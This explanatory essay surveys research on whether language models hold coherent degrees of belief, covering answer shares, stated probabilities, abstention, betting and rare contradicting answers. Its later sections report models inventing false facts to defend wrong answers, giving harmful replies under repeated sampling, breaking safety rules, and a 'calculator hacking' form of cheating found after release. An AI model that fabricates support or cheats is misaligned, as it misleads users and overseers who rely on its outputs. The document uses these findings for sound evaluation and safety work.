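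"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" tested P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being true, in base models of up to 52 billion parameters on trivia, arithmetic, code and other tasks. P(True) helped separate right answers from wrong ones, and did so better in larger models. It was well calibrated when the prompt included worked examples, but less so without them. The examples improved calibration more than they improved the separation of right answers from wrong ones. They may therefore have helped the model express its confidence on the right scale, while adding little to what it knew about each answer.

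The models tended to rate their own samples as too plausible. Their judgements often improved significantly when the prompt included several other answers the model had sampled for the same question. Those samples come from the model's own answer distribution, so they should have added nothing if P(True) already took the whole distribution into account. A single judgement therefore seems to leave out some of the information that repeated sampling reveals. The models also could not distinguish their own text from text someone else had supplied, so they may have treated the samples as other people's opinions.

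In another experiment, the researchers trained models to predict, from the question alone, what fraction of their sampled answers would be correct. A model could do well at this by learning which questions are hard in general, without any information about itself. To test for such information, the researchers compared two models of similar ability trained on different data. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other model's, so the predictions seem to contain at least a little information about the particular model.

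### Can a model describe what it would say?

A single number leaves out most of the answer distribution. A summary such as "It's probably Paris, but it could be Vienna" would be more informative. In *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025) tested whether 20 models can accurately summarize their own answer distributions this way.

To compute their score, called SelfReflect, the researchers sample 50 answers from a model, then take a new answer from it and hide one word. A second language model guesses the word twice, once after reading the 50 answers and once after reading the summary. If the summary contains the same information as the answers, the two sets of guesses should be the same. The score is the average distance between them, so lower is better. It agreed with human raters who judged summaries nearly as well as the raters agreed with one another (0.69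 and 0.72 on a scale where 1 is perfect).

The models had to summarise their possible answers to factual questions from three collections. Asking for a summary directly didn't consistently do better than the greedy answer, which usually mentions only one possibility. Having the model reason about the possible answers first didn't help either, and models trained to reason did no better. These are some of the scores, in thousandths:

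| Model | Greedy answer | Summary on request | Summary of 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 96 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 88 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 84 |
| QwQ 32B (reasoning model) | 96 | 105 | 90 |

For the last column, each model sampled 20 answers and then summarised them. The summary beat the greedy answer for 19 of the 20 models and tied with it for the smallest.

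The greedy answer is hard to beat because models often give the same answer every time, which makes that single answer the ideal summary. On 36% of questions, Qwen2.5 72B used reasoning to produce a summary with several possible answers, although its samples contained only one. When asked where else Reicha might have died, a model may list cities that sound plausible for a composer, including some it would never name if asked only where he died.

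Summarising samples doesn't require self-knowledge, since the model only has to read a list. People who summarised Qwen2.5 72B's samples did about as well as the model. So most of these models can describe a distribution when they see samples from it, but they can't reliably describe it without them. This isn't strong evidence that they lack credences. A person who is 60% sure that Reicha died in Paris would probably also do badly if asked how often she would name each of the other cities in 50 separate conversations.

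### Do the hedges match the shares?

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) argues that a model's wording should reflect how likely it is to contradict itself. A model that says "I'm confident" should give the same answer when asked again, while one that says "I'm not sure" may well give a conflicting answer. The paper calls this faithful uncertainty, and it's a more modest goal than being right because the wording only has to match the model's internal state, not the world.

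They measure the model's confidence in a claim by sampling more answers:

confidence = 1 − fraction of samples that contradict the claim

A second language model then estimates how likely a reader would think the claim is, judging only by the wording. They call this decisiveness. The score for a response is

faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|

where the average covers all the claims in the response. If 40% of a model's answers contradict "Reicha died in Paris", its confidence is 0.6. If it states the claim flatly, with a decisiveness of 1, it scores 0.6. If it says "I think it was Paris", and readers take this to mean 70%, it scores 0.9.

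A model that is usually consistent could get a high average score by always sounding certain. To prevent this, researchers group claims by the model's confidence and give each group equal weight. A model that always sounds certain then scores about 0.5. Yona and colleagues say leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7, although they report no new measurements for this range.

The paper describes 0.5 as the score of a model whose wording has no connection with its confidence. If confidence levels are spread evenly, a model that always sounds certain would get that score, but a model that always sounds 50% sure would be off by only 0.25 on average and would score 0.75. So even a score of 0.7 doesn't show that a model adjusts its hedges to its confidence.

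The measure also assumes that answer shares are the right standard for judging a model's stated confidence. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.6 that the answer is "Paris", but training has raised its share of "Paris" answers to 92%. If it accurately reports 60% confidence, it scores only 0.68, whereas it would score 1 if it reported 92%. A low score therefore shows that the stated confidence and the answer shares disagree, but we need other evidence to decide which is closer to the model's credence.

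A high score also would not prove that the model's hedging depends on its internal state. Yona and colleagues warn that a model could learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question mentions someone obscure. It would then hedge about where Reicha died because he is a little-known composer, even if it could reliably give the right answer.

### One number behind sixteen responses

The sixteen-prompt test by Smolin and Wilder treats each response as an imperfect sign of a possible hidden degree of belief, a number z between 0 and 1, rather than as the belief itself. It assumes the responses have nothing in common except z, so if z exists, some responses should be enough to predict the others.

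They tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three areas. A model had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, or which version of a social science experiment had produced the higher average result. For each case, three prompts asked how likely something was, and one asked for a simple decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other 12 asked for decisions under stated conditions, with the same problem put in three ways. For example, these instructions should all lead to the same choice:

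- Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%.
- Accept a bet that gains four points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise.
- Decide whether to screen, given that missing a case is four times as costly as screening a healthy patient.

A model with a credence of 0.25 should screen the patient and accept the bet. It should not screen the patient if the threshold rises to 33.3%, and it should decline the bet if the payout is only two points.

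For a numerical report, Smolin and Wilder assume that the model's answers scatter around z. For each yes/no decision, the probability of "yes" is given by

ln[P(yes) / P(no)] = α + β ln[z / (1 − z)]

Here α is a lean towards one answer, like the habit of saying "yes" in the complement check, and β is how sharply the decision depends on z. β must be positive, so a higher z always makes "yes" more likely. Without a restriction like this, one number could in principle encode any behaviour.

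If α is 0 and β is 1, the formula reduces to P(yes) = z, and the share of "yes" answers equals the credence. Reading a share directly as a degree of belief therefore assumes these two values. If β is larger, the model behaves more like someone with a fixed threshold. With α at 0, β has the same effect on the share as a temperature of 1/β, so a credence of 0.6 gives a share of 69% when β is 2 and 98% when β is 10.

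The single-number account fitted the strongest models well. When Smolin and Wilder inferred z from the probability reports and predicted the decisions, or the other way round, their predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time and explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the responses. The account fitted weaker models much worse. Their decisions rose with z only weakly and with a lot of noise, while stronger models' decisions came closer to switching at a sharp threshold.

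This trend supports the forced-choice objection. However, the experiment doesn't measure β for a bare factual question like the one about Reicha, and the prompts included instructions to reason before every response.

A statistical model with two hidden numbers predicted the responses no better than the one with a single hidden number. For the best language models, a single stated probability provided over 90% of the predictive power of all the other responses combined. So asking a strong language model how likely something is seems to be a good way to find out its z.

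z seems to be more than a risk score. A program that added points for age and high blood pressure would also make its responses to different prompts about a patient rise and fall together, and few people would say that it had beliefs. But the score alone wouldn't determine when to accept a four-to-one bet. GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model and the strongest of the three whose thresholds Smolin and Wilder illustrate, changed its decisions close to the probability stated or implied in each instruction. Predictions for the strongest models also remained accurate when the researchers fitted the formula to two areas and tested it on the third.

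Weaker models applied different thresholds to equivalent problems. They often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to make the same choice in another form, which might reflect caution about risk. Smolin and Wilder think that such a model may have a single degree of belief but fail to turn it into the right action on the right numerical scale. For example, it might report a 60% probability for an event and still refuse a two-to-one bet on it, even though that bet is profitable on average at any probability above one-third.

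### When the belief forms during the reasoning

The probability that a model states depends partly on the reasoning it has just sampled, and Smolin and Wilder also tested whether its decisions depend on that reasoning. They sampled 20 chains of reasoning for each case and gave the model all 16 prompts after each chain. Responses that followed the same chain generally predicted one another better than responses that followed different chains did. But responses still predicted those from other chains to some extent, which suggests that the model starts each conversation with similar beliefs, which then diverge as it reasons.

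A model that says "yes" whenever its credence is above 0.5 can still produce a 60/40 split if its reasoning about Reicha leads to different credences in different conversations. If those credences follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution with an average of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.20, the model will say "yes" about 60% of the time. The share is also about 60% if the average is 0.52 and the standard deviation is 0.08, but it rises to about 98% if the average is 0.60 and the standard deviation is 0.05.

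In this account, the model has one degree of belief in each conversation and acts on it sensibly. The share of "yes" answers is the fraction of conversations in which its reasoning ended above the threshold, not its degree of belief. Asking the model for a probability at the end of each conversation would distinguish these cases, because the numbers would cluster around 0.55, 0.52 or 0.60.

### Declining to answer

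A model could produce coherent responses without its confidence causing any of them. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tried to test whether confidence affects what models do by giving them the option not to answer. They turned 1,000 factual questions from SimpleQA into four-option multiple-choice questions and ran the experiment in four phases.

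In the first phase, models had to choose one of the four options. The researchers measured confidence in two ways. One was the output probability of the chosen option, corrected for overconfidence using a separate set of questions. For the other, they showed the model its answer in a separate step and asked it to rate its confidence on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

GPT-4o's raw output probabilities were a poor guide to both its accuracy and its actions. Matching them to its accuracy took a large correction, equivalent to a temperature of 4.1. With two options, this would turn a raw probability of 95% into about 67%. The corrected probabilities also predicted its later decisions to abstain better than the raw ones did.

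In the second phase, the same questions included a fifth option to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them, and its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer everything. Its confidence in the first phase predicted when it would abstain, with an effect about ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty or subject matter. It was equally likely to answer or abstain when its corrected confidence was about 77%. Around that point, abstention fell gradually, by about 12 percentage points for each 10-point rise in confidence.

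In the third phase, the researchers altered Gemma 3 27B's hidden states. They averaged the hidden states on questions where the model strongly preferred an answer to abstaining, and subtracted the average for questions where the preference was weak. They then added a small multiple of this difference to the hidden states, or subtracted it from them, while the model processed new questions. Gemma normally abstained on 28.2% of these questions. Pushing it towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and pushing it towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

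The intervention clearly changed the model's behaviour, but it is less clear that it did so by changing a belief about the answer. Kumaran and colleagues built the difference from trials in which the model could abstain, so it could partly represent a tendency to abstain. They estimate that 67% of the effect came through shifts in confidence and 26% through changes in the rule that turns confidence into action. But their measure of confidence shifts includes the probability of the abstain option. Because Gemma always chose the most probable option, this measure is very close to the choice it is supposed to explain.

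In the fourth phase, models were told to answer only if their confidence was above a stated threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%. They abstained more at higher thresholds, and their confidence from the first phase still predicted which questions they would decline. But they didn't follow the thresholds exactly. When GPT-4o's confidence was 80%, it abstained about half the time even at a threshold of only about 46%. Gemma barely responded to the original instructions, so the researchers tried 20 rewordings and kept the one that worked best.

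The correlation between the two measures of confidence was only about 0.3 to 0.4, lower than we would expect if both expressed one credence. The stated ratings were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, but each measure helped to predict abstention even after the researchers controlled for the other. This was true of all four models in the main analysis.

The researchers then looked at Gemma's hidden state just before it answered. A linear formula applied to this state explained 58% of the variation in the corrected output probabilities and 39% of the variation in the stated ratings. After they accounted for this state, each measure added almost nothing to predictions of the other. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that both measures are partial readouts of a richer internal state.

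That state could contain two different judgements, such as how strongly the evidence favours an option and how reliable the model's own answer seems. For a coherent believer the two would match, because being 60% sure that Reicha died in Paris also means being 60% sure that "Paris" is a correct answer. If they differ in Gemma, no single number fully determines both the confidence it reports and whether it answers.

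This seems to conflict with the finding that a second hidden number didn't help predict the sixteen responses. But in that study, models reasoned before each response, which may have let them combine different signals into one estimate. Three of the four models in the abstention study had to answer with a single digit and no visible reasoning.

### Betting against a stated belief

The strongest evidence against a single degree of belief comes from bets. Pal and colleagues took 366 questions about future events from Metaculus, a forecasting website, and measured the models' beliefs by asking for a probability and by reading the probability of a "true" answer. They then told the models the site's current forecast, treated it as a market price, and asked how they would bet up to $100.

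The best bet depends on the goal. A model that wants to maximise its expected winnings should bet everything on the side that it thinks the market underrates. To maximise the expected logarithm of its money, it should follow the Kelly criterion, which balances growth against the risk of large losses. If p is its credence and m is the market price, the fraction of its money to bet on "yes" when p is above m is

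(p − m) / (1 − m)

With a credence of 0.6 and a price of 0.5, this is 0.2, so the model should bet $20 on "yes". If the price is 0.7, it should bet about $14 on "no", even though its credence in "yes" is above 0.5.

Many models bet on the wrong side. Their bets never matched their measured beliefs more than 79% of the time in any version of the test, and the GPT models bet against those beliefs more often than not. Under the logarithmic goal, most models' bets were further from the ideal amount than a bet of zero would have been. Poor arithmetic doesn't explain this for the stronger models, because GPT-4o and both Gemini models bet perfectly when the event was a fair coin toss. On those tosses, every model except Gemma 2 9B chose the right side each time.

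Random variation could produce some of the mismatches. Stated probabilities can vary between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.10. If a model's average estimate is five percentage points above the market price, an individual estimate will fall below the price about 31% of the time. The model makes one estimate when it reports its belief and another when it bets, so the two will be on different sides of the price in about 43% of cases (2 × 0.31 × 0.69). But this rate can't exceed 50%, so random variation alone doesn't explain why the GPT models usually bet against their beliefs. The sides a model chose under the two goals also had a correlation of about 0.85 to 0.90, so its bets were fairly stable.

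Seeing the market price may have changed the models' estimates. The price comes from at least 100 forecasters, so it is evidence about the event. Suppose a model first reports that an event is 60% likely, then sees a price of 75%. It may infer that the forecasters have information it lacks, raise its estimate to 80%, and bet on "yes". That bet fits the new estimate, but the researchers would count it as inconsistent because they compare it with the estimate the model reported before it saw the price. The betting prompt even told the model to form its own estimate after reading the price and before betting. Asking the model to report that estimate with its bet would show whether the estimate had changed.

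### Model strength, task or measure?

The models in the betting study are older and generally weaker than the best ones in the sixteen-prompt study, so ability may explain the difference. Smolin and Wilder found that coherence rose with ability, and that weaker models were especially inconsistent about bets. In the betting study, models that forecast better also tended to bet more in line with their beliefs, with correlations between 0.54 and 0.64 in three of the four versions of the test and 0.11 in the other. But each correlation covers only seven models, and GPT-4o did badly despite being one of the stronger ones.

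How researchers measure belief also matters, but it can't explain every mismatch between a model's bets and its beliefs. A model might give the answer "true" a probability of 95% when its credence in the claim is only 65%. If the market price is 75%, the model should bet on "no", and the researchers would wrongly count this as betting against its belief. Having the model state a probability avoids this problem, yet the mismatches appeared with stated probabilities as well.

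A difference between the tasks could matter more. In the sixteen-prompt study, the model saw the same evidence about a patient each time, and the terms of the bet gave no evidence about whether the patient was ill. In the betting study, the price supplied new evidence after the model reported its estimate and before it bet. Since no model took part in both studies, we can't yet separate the effect of the task from the effect of ability. Running the market test on a model such as GPT-5.6 Terra, with and without a chance to revise its estimate, would help separate them.

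Pal and colleagues also asked three small open models each question 100 times at temperature 1, and used the share of answers that agreed with the model's greedy answer as its confidence in that answer. They then challenged the greedy answer, for example by telling the model the answer was wrong. A model that acts on its confidence should defend an answer with a 95% share more often than one with a 60% share.

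To measure this, the researchers sorted the answers into ten groups by confidence and calculated the rank correlation between a group's confidence and how often the model stood by its answers. The correlations, averaged over four sets of questions, were 0.59, 0.57 and 0.68 for the three models, so the models tended to stand by answers with higher shares more often when challenged. When the researchers instead measured confidence by asking the model whether its answer was true, the averages were 0.04, 0.76 and 0.42. On hard science questions, however, the correlation for answer shares was only 0.02 for Llama and 0.12 for Gemma. These models are more likely to give up an answer with a 60% share under pressure than one with a higher share, but how reliably the share predicts this depends heavily on the subject.

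## What does a rare contradicting answer show?

Suppose a model is asked many times whether Reicha died in Paris, and it answers "yes" 99 times and "no" once. This split is even easier to reconcile with a single state than a 60/40 split is, so the one "no" need not mean that the model also believes Reicha did not die in Paris. If the shares are credences, then under a Lockean threshold of 0.95 the model believes outright that he died in Paris and has no conflicting outright belief.

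### How often a rare answer turns up

If "no" has a probability p, the chance that it appears at least once in n independent answers is

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Probability of "no" | 10 answers | 100 answers | 300 answers | 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 10% |

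A test that counts any contradiction will find more of them the more answers it samples, even though the model hasn't changed. The stricter version of the MASK benchmark, which counts a model as lying if it lies at least once in ten runs, has this property.

Repeated sampling can greatly increase the share of requests that get a harmful reply. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gave five open models 313 requests they should refuse, and sampled 10,000 replies to each request at temperature 1. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests under greedy decoding, but gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them in 10,000 samples per request. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%. The number of samples also changed which models looked safer. A Llama model gave harmful replies to fewer requests than a Qwen model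 in small samples, but to more after 1,000 samples per request.

The absence of a "no" doesn't prove much either. If "no" never appears in n answers, the highest probability that is still reasonably compatible with this is the one that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which is

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three in statistics, if a model answers "yes" 100 times in a row, the probability of "no" could still be up to about 3%, at 95% confidence. After 1,000 such answers, the upper bound is about 0.3%. The rule covers one answer chosen in advance. For an open question such as "Where did Reicha die?", the model could have named many cities that it didn't, and the bound is more likely to fail for at least one of them. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) develops wider bounds that cover all the unseen outcomes together.

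One "no" in 100 answers also gives a very imprecise estimate of the underlying probability, with an exact 95% confidence interval from about 0.03% to 5.4%. If a researcher looks at the question only because a "no" turned up, 1% is probably too high. Suppose she asks 1,000 questions 100 times each, and the true chance of an odd answer is 0.1% for every question. About 95 questions will produce at least one odd answer, and for each of those, odd answers will make up at least 1% of the sample, which is at least ten times the true rate. She should therefore discard the sample that caught her attention and collect a new one.

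Measuring a very small probability by sampling takes many samples. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) says that a reliable estimate of a probability of one in 100,000 may take about a million. Even then, the answer would occur only about ten times, so the standard error would be about a third of the estimate. Kim, Gu and colleagues calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) that reducing the error to a tenth of the estimate takes ten million samples. For a one-word answer, a researcher who can see the token probabilities can read the probability of "no" directly instead of sampling.

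### Where a single "no" can come from

Softmax always gives "no" some probability, because exp(z) is above zero for every logit z. If the logit for "yes" is higher by d and other tokens have negligible probability, the probability of "no" is 1 / (1 + e^d). A gap of 4.6 gives 1%, a gap of 6.9 gives 0.1%, and a gap of 13.8 gives one in a million. Even a model that is as sure as possible would therefore say "no" if sampled enough times, so the mere possibility of "no" isn't evidence about what the model believes. But softmax alone doesn't explain why the probability is 1% rather than one in a million.

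The sampling settings also affect how often a rare answer appears. If "no" has a probability of 1% at temperature 1, it has a probability of about 9% at temperature 2, and top-p sampling can remove it completely.

A rare contradicting answer may also come from a small but real credence. If the model has a credence of 0.01 that Reicha died somewhere other than Paris, it should also give a probability of about 99% that he died in Paris. It should accept a bet on Paris that gains one point and risks 50, which is worth taking at any credence above 0.98, but decline one that risks 200. The model's doubt could also be much greater than 1%. If training on rewards has sharpened its answers as much as a temperature of one-sixth would, a credence of only 0.68 in Paris would produce "yes" 99% of the time.

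In a longer reply, an unlucky first word can lead to a whole argument for the wrong answer. Once the system has sampled "No", the model has to continue from that word and may write "No, he died in Vienna in 1836". Someone who reads only this reply would think the model was sure of Vienna.

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) studied this process in the ChatGPT and GPT-4 of the time. The researchers asked both models 1,500 yes/no questions about prime numbers, US senators and flight connections. The models began with "yes" or "no" over 95% of the time. When that answer was wrong, as it often was, they then made up facts to support it. For example, GPT-4 wrote that 9677 isn't prime because it equals 13 × 745. When asked about these supporting claims in a new conversation, ChatGPT identified 67% of its false claims as false, and GPT-4 identified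 87%.

The rate at which ChatGPT rejected its false claims ranged from 37% for factorisations to 97% for flights. Because all the claims were false, a habit of answering "no" would also have raised these figures. Zhang and colleagues used greedy decoding, so random sampling didn't cause the wrong first words. Error rates were similar at temperatures of 0.6 and 0.9. Their results show that a model will defend a wrong first word with claims it would otherwise reject, but not how often random sampling produces the wrong first word.

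If snowballing causes a rare "no", the model should reject the supporting claim when asked about it separately. The "no" should also become rarer when the model reasons before answering. In the 2023 experiments, asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the average error rate from 60% to 9% for ChatGPT and from 83% to 4% for GPT-4.

Sometimes a rare "no" is a mistake by the program that classifies the replies. A program that looks only at the first word would record "No doubt about it, he died in Paris" as a "no". Reading the replies recorded as "no" can reveal such mistakes, and this check is more important for rarer answers. Misreading one reply in 1,000 hardly affects a 60/40 split, but it could account for every "no" in a 99.9/0.1 split.

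The same problem affects large automated studies. A language model graded the replies that Angell and colleagues collected. If the grader wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, it would flag at least one reply to 63% of the requests even if every reply was harmless. Such mistakes can't be the main explanation for Llama's 74% if the grader makes them equally often with every model, because only 17.9% of the requests produced a flagged reply from Olmo 3 7B.

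The model may also have answered a different question. If the prompt says only "Reicha", the model may occasionally answer about Anton's uncle Josef, a cellist who died in Bonn. The "no" would then be true and wouldn't contradict the other 99 answers. A longer reply will often show which Reicha the answer is about, and the "no" should disappear when the prompt gives the full name.

### Right answers that a model almost never gives

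A rare answer can also be the one the model has better grounds for. In *Inside-Out* (2025), Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues asked three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a book or which company made a product. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question at temperature 1. They also trained a linear classifier that used a model's hidden state as it processed a question and an answer to predict whether the answer was correct.

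On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. The researchers then added the right answer to the list by hand and had the classifier score every candidate. On 9% of all the questions, the classifier scored the right answer above every wrong one, even though the model hadn't produced it in 1,000 samples. By the rule of three, the model's chance of producing such an answer in one sample is probably below 0.3%.

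Gekhman and colleagues conclude that a model can know an answer perfectly and still fail to give it. But their definition of knowledge requires only that the right answer score highest, and with nine wrong candidates, a random ranking would achieve this one time in ten. Chance is less likely to explain their broader finding that the classifier ranked answers better than the models' own output probabilities did, for all three models and all four types of question. However, the classifier learned from labelled examples, so it isn't clear that the model itself could use the information the classifier found.

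One of their examples involves both hidden knowledge and a second reading of the question. They asked Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and the correct answer, "Volvo", 1.2%, but the classifier scored "Volvo" above "BMW". Someone who saw 76 answers of "BMW" and one of "Volvo" might have dismissed "Volvo" as a slip.

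The researchers also measured P(True), the probability that Gemma calls a candidate answer true when asked to judge it. P(True) was 0.98 for both "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group". They can't both be right, so credences of 0.98 in each would be badly incoherent. This is much better evidence of inconsistency than a rare "Volvo" among the samples, because Gemma called two incompatible answers true when it judged each one. But it might just have a strong tendency to call plausible answers true.

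### Separating slips from low credence

A slip is an answer that the model gives by an accident of sampling and would reject on review. A researcher can test whether a rare "no" about Reicha is a slip by comparing how often the model answers "no" with how often it slips on questions whose answers it surely knows.

She needs control questions with the same form and sampling settings, such as "Did Frédéric Chopin die in Paris?" Half of them should have "no" as the right answer, in case the model slips more easily in one direction. She should choose very widely known facts. If she instead chose questions that the model had answered correctly in every sample, she would exclude the slips she wants to count.

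Suppose that she asks 50 control questions 200 times each and gets 10 wrong answers, a slip rate of 0.1%. She then draws 1,000 new answers to the Reicha question. If "no" is only a slip there too, she should expect about one, and larger numbers quickly become improbable:

| "No" answers in 1,000 | Chance of at least this many from slips alone |
|---|---|
| 1 | 63% |
| 3 | 8% |
| 5 | 0.4% |
| 10 | about 1 in 10 million |

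If she gets ten, the 1% is real, and something about this question makes "no" more likely than on the controls. If she gets one or two, she has no reason to think the model doubts where Reicha died.

This comparison assumes that slips are about equally common on all easy questions. Experiments by Kim and colleagues give some reason to doubt this. The researchers varied the names and numbers in simple maths problems to produce roughly 100,000 versions of each, and counted a version as a failure when the model's most common answer out of several was wrong. On one problem, with 16 answers per version, gpt-oss-20b failed on 0.0254% of versions and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 0.0614%.

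Independent slips can't explain these failures. If each answer had a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least 8 out of 16 were wrong would be about one in a trillion. The models must have repeatedly gotten certain versions wrong. On another problem, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures occurred when one of the fractions was 2/7. An average slip rate can therefore hide one control question that the model often gets wrong. The researcher should check whether her 10 wrong answers are spread over many questions. If they all came from one, she should replace that question, because the model may not know the answer.

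Next, she shows the model the odd answer in a new conversation, without saying where it came from, and asks whether it is correct. She should do this many times, and do the same with the usual answer and with some wrong answers to the control questions. The two results together narrow down the cause:

| "No" compared with the slip rate | Model's verdict on "no" | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| About the same | Nearly always rejects it | A slip |
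| Clearly higher | Nearly always rejects it | A small credence, or a quirk of this prompt |
| Clearly higher | Often accepts it | More doubt than the share suggests |
| About the same | Often accepts it | Hidden knowledge, or a habit of agreeing |

The wrong answers to the control questions help interpret the last two rows. If the model often accepts those answers too, it probably agrees too readily with what it reads, and its verdict on Reicha is weak evidence.

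The test can't distinguish every slip from a very low credence. A model with a credence of 0.01 that Reicha died elsewhere should also reject "no" nearly every time. Asking the model for a probability won't help much, because it would report almost 100% if the "no" was a slip and 99% if it had a small doubt, and a model's stated probabilities can vary by ten points between runs. The review is better at finding a larger doubt that sampling misses, such as when a model gives an answer 99% of the time but has a credence of only 0.68 in it.

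The model's verdict is also a sampled output, and it can be wrong in the same way as the original answer. GPT-4 generated the false claim that Willis Smith, a senator from North Carolina, went to Dartmouth College. When Zhang and colleagues asked about this in a new conversation, GPT-4 confirmed it. Treating the verdict as the model's real opinion assumes that a model's judgments of answers reflect its beliefs better than the answers themselves do. That seems reasonable for snowballed claims, where the first answer influenced what followed, but it is less obvious for one-word answers.

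For a one-word reply, there may also be no fact about whether a particular "no" was a slip, since that run differs from the 99 that produced "yes" only in the random number drawn. We can instead investigate why the distribution gives "no" a probability of 1%. To show that the model has contradictory beliefs, we would still need evidence that it firmly accepts both claims. A rare "no" is evidence against that, since the model seldom denies that Reicha died in Paris.

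### Why rare answers matter in practice

Suppose a model answers that two drugs are dangerous together in 99.9% of its responses and that they are safe together in the other 0.1%. If a million people ask, about 1,000 of them will get the answer that the combination is safe. This would be a serious problem even if all of those answers were slips that the model would reject on review.

The expected number of occurrences is the number of queries times the probability. Angell and colleagues give the example of a model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful reply. It will produce one such reply a day on average, although the chance of at least one on any day is only 63%. Kim and colleagues mention that GPT-5.2 Thinking broke the rules in 0.0559% of cases on OpenAI's internal safety benchmarks. At that rate, a million queries would produce over 500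 violations. Ordinary queries are probably easier to handle than those in a safety benchmark, so the rate in normal use could be much lower.

Developers would like to know about such answers before they release a model. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict them from small tests. For each prompt i, they measure the probability p_i that the model responds in some unwanted way. If users send n prompts once each, the chance of at least one unwanted response is

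1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_n)

A thousand prompts with a probability of 0.1% each would give a 63% chance, even though no single prompt looks dangerous.

Most of the risk often comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities, and a small test may not include any of those. Jones and colleagues therefore extrapolate. They convert each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

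ln(fraction of prompts that score above ψ) = aψ + b

The method predicts the worst of 90,000 prompts by extending the line to the score that only one prompt in 90,000 should exceed. When it was applied to tests of 900 prompts, 86% of the forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Such forecasts are useful as warnings, but a forecast of 0.1% could still mean anything from 0.01% to 1%. The method also depends heavily on which ten prompts happen to score highest, and it assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts as those in the test.

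In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI compared similar forecasts with what happened after release. They took conversations with earlier models, had a new model write the next reply, and counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Their predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. The largest miss for GPT-5.4 was a form of cheating called calculator hacking, which they predicted in 1.7 out of 100,000 replies and later found in 35.2. They attribute this miss mainly to differences between the simulation and the real system. They expected to detect new kinds of misbehaviour only at rates above about 3 in 100,000 replies. By the rule of three, it takes about 100,000 replies without a single case to rule out a rate that high.

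These forecasts combine two kinds of rarity. If a wrong answer appears 1,000 times in a million conversations, the model might have a 0.1% chance of giving it in each one, or it might give it every time in response to one prompt in 1,000. In the second case, the model never contradicts itself on any one prompt. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) studies only this second kind. It uses greedy decoding, so all the variation comes from the prompts.

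A rare wrong answer may be a random slip, or it may be the answer the model always gives to a particular prompt. A developer can tell which by resampling the prompts that produced it, and the remedies differ. If the model has a 1% chance of slipping on each one-word answer, taking the majority of three answers reduces the error rate to about 0.03%. Taking the majority doesn't help if the model gives the wrong answer to a prompt every time.
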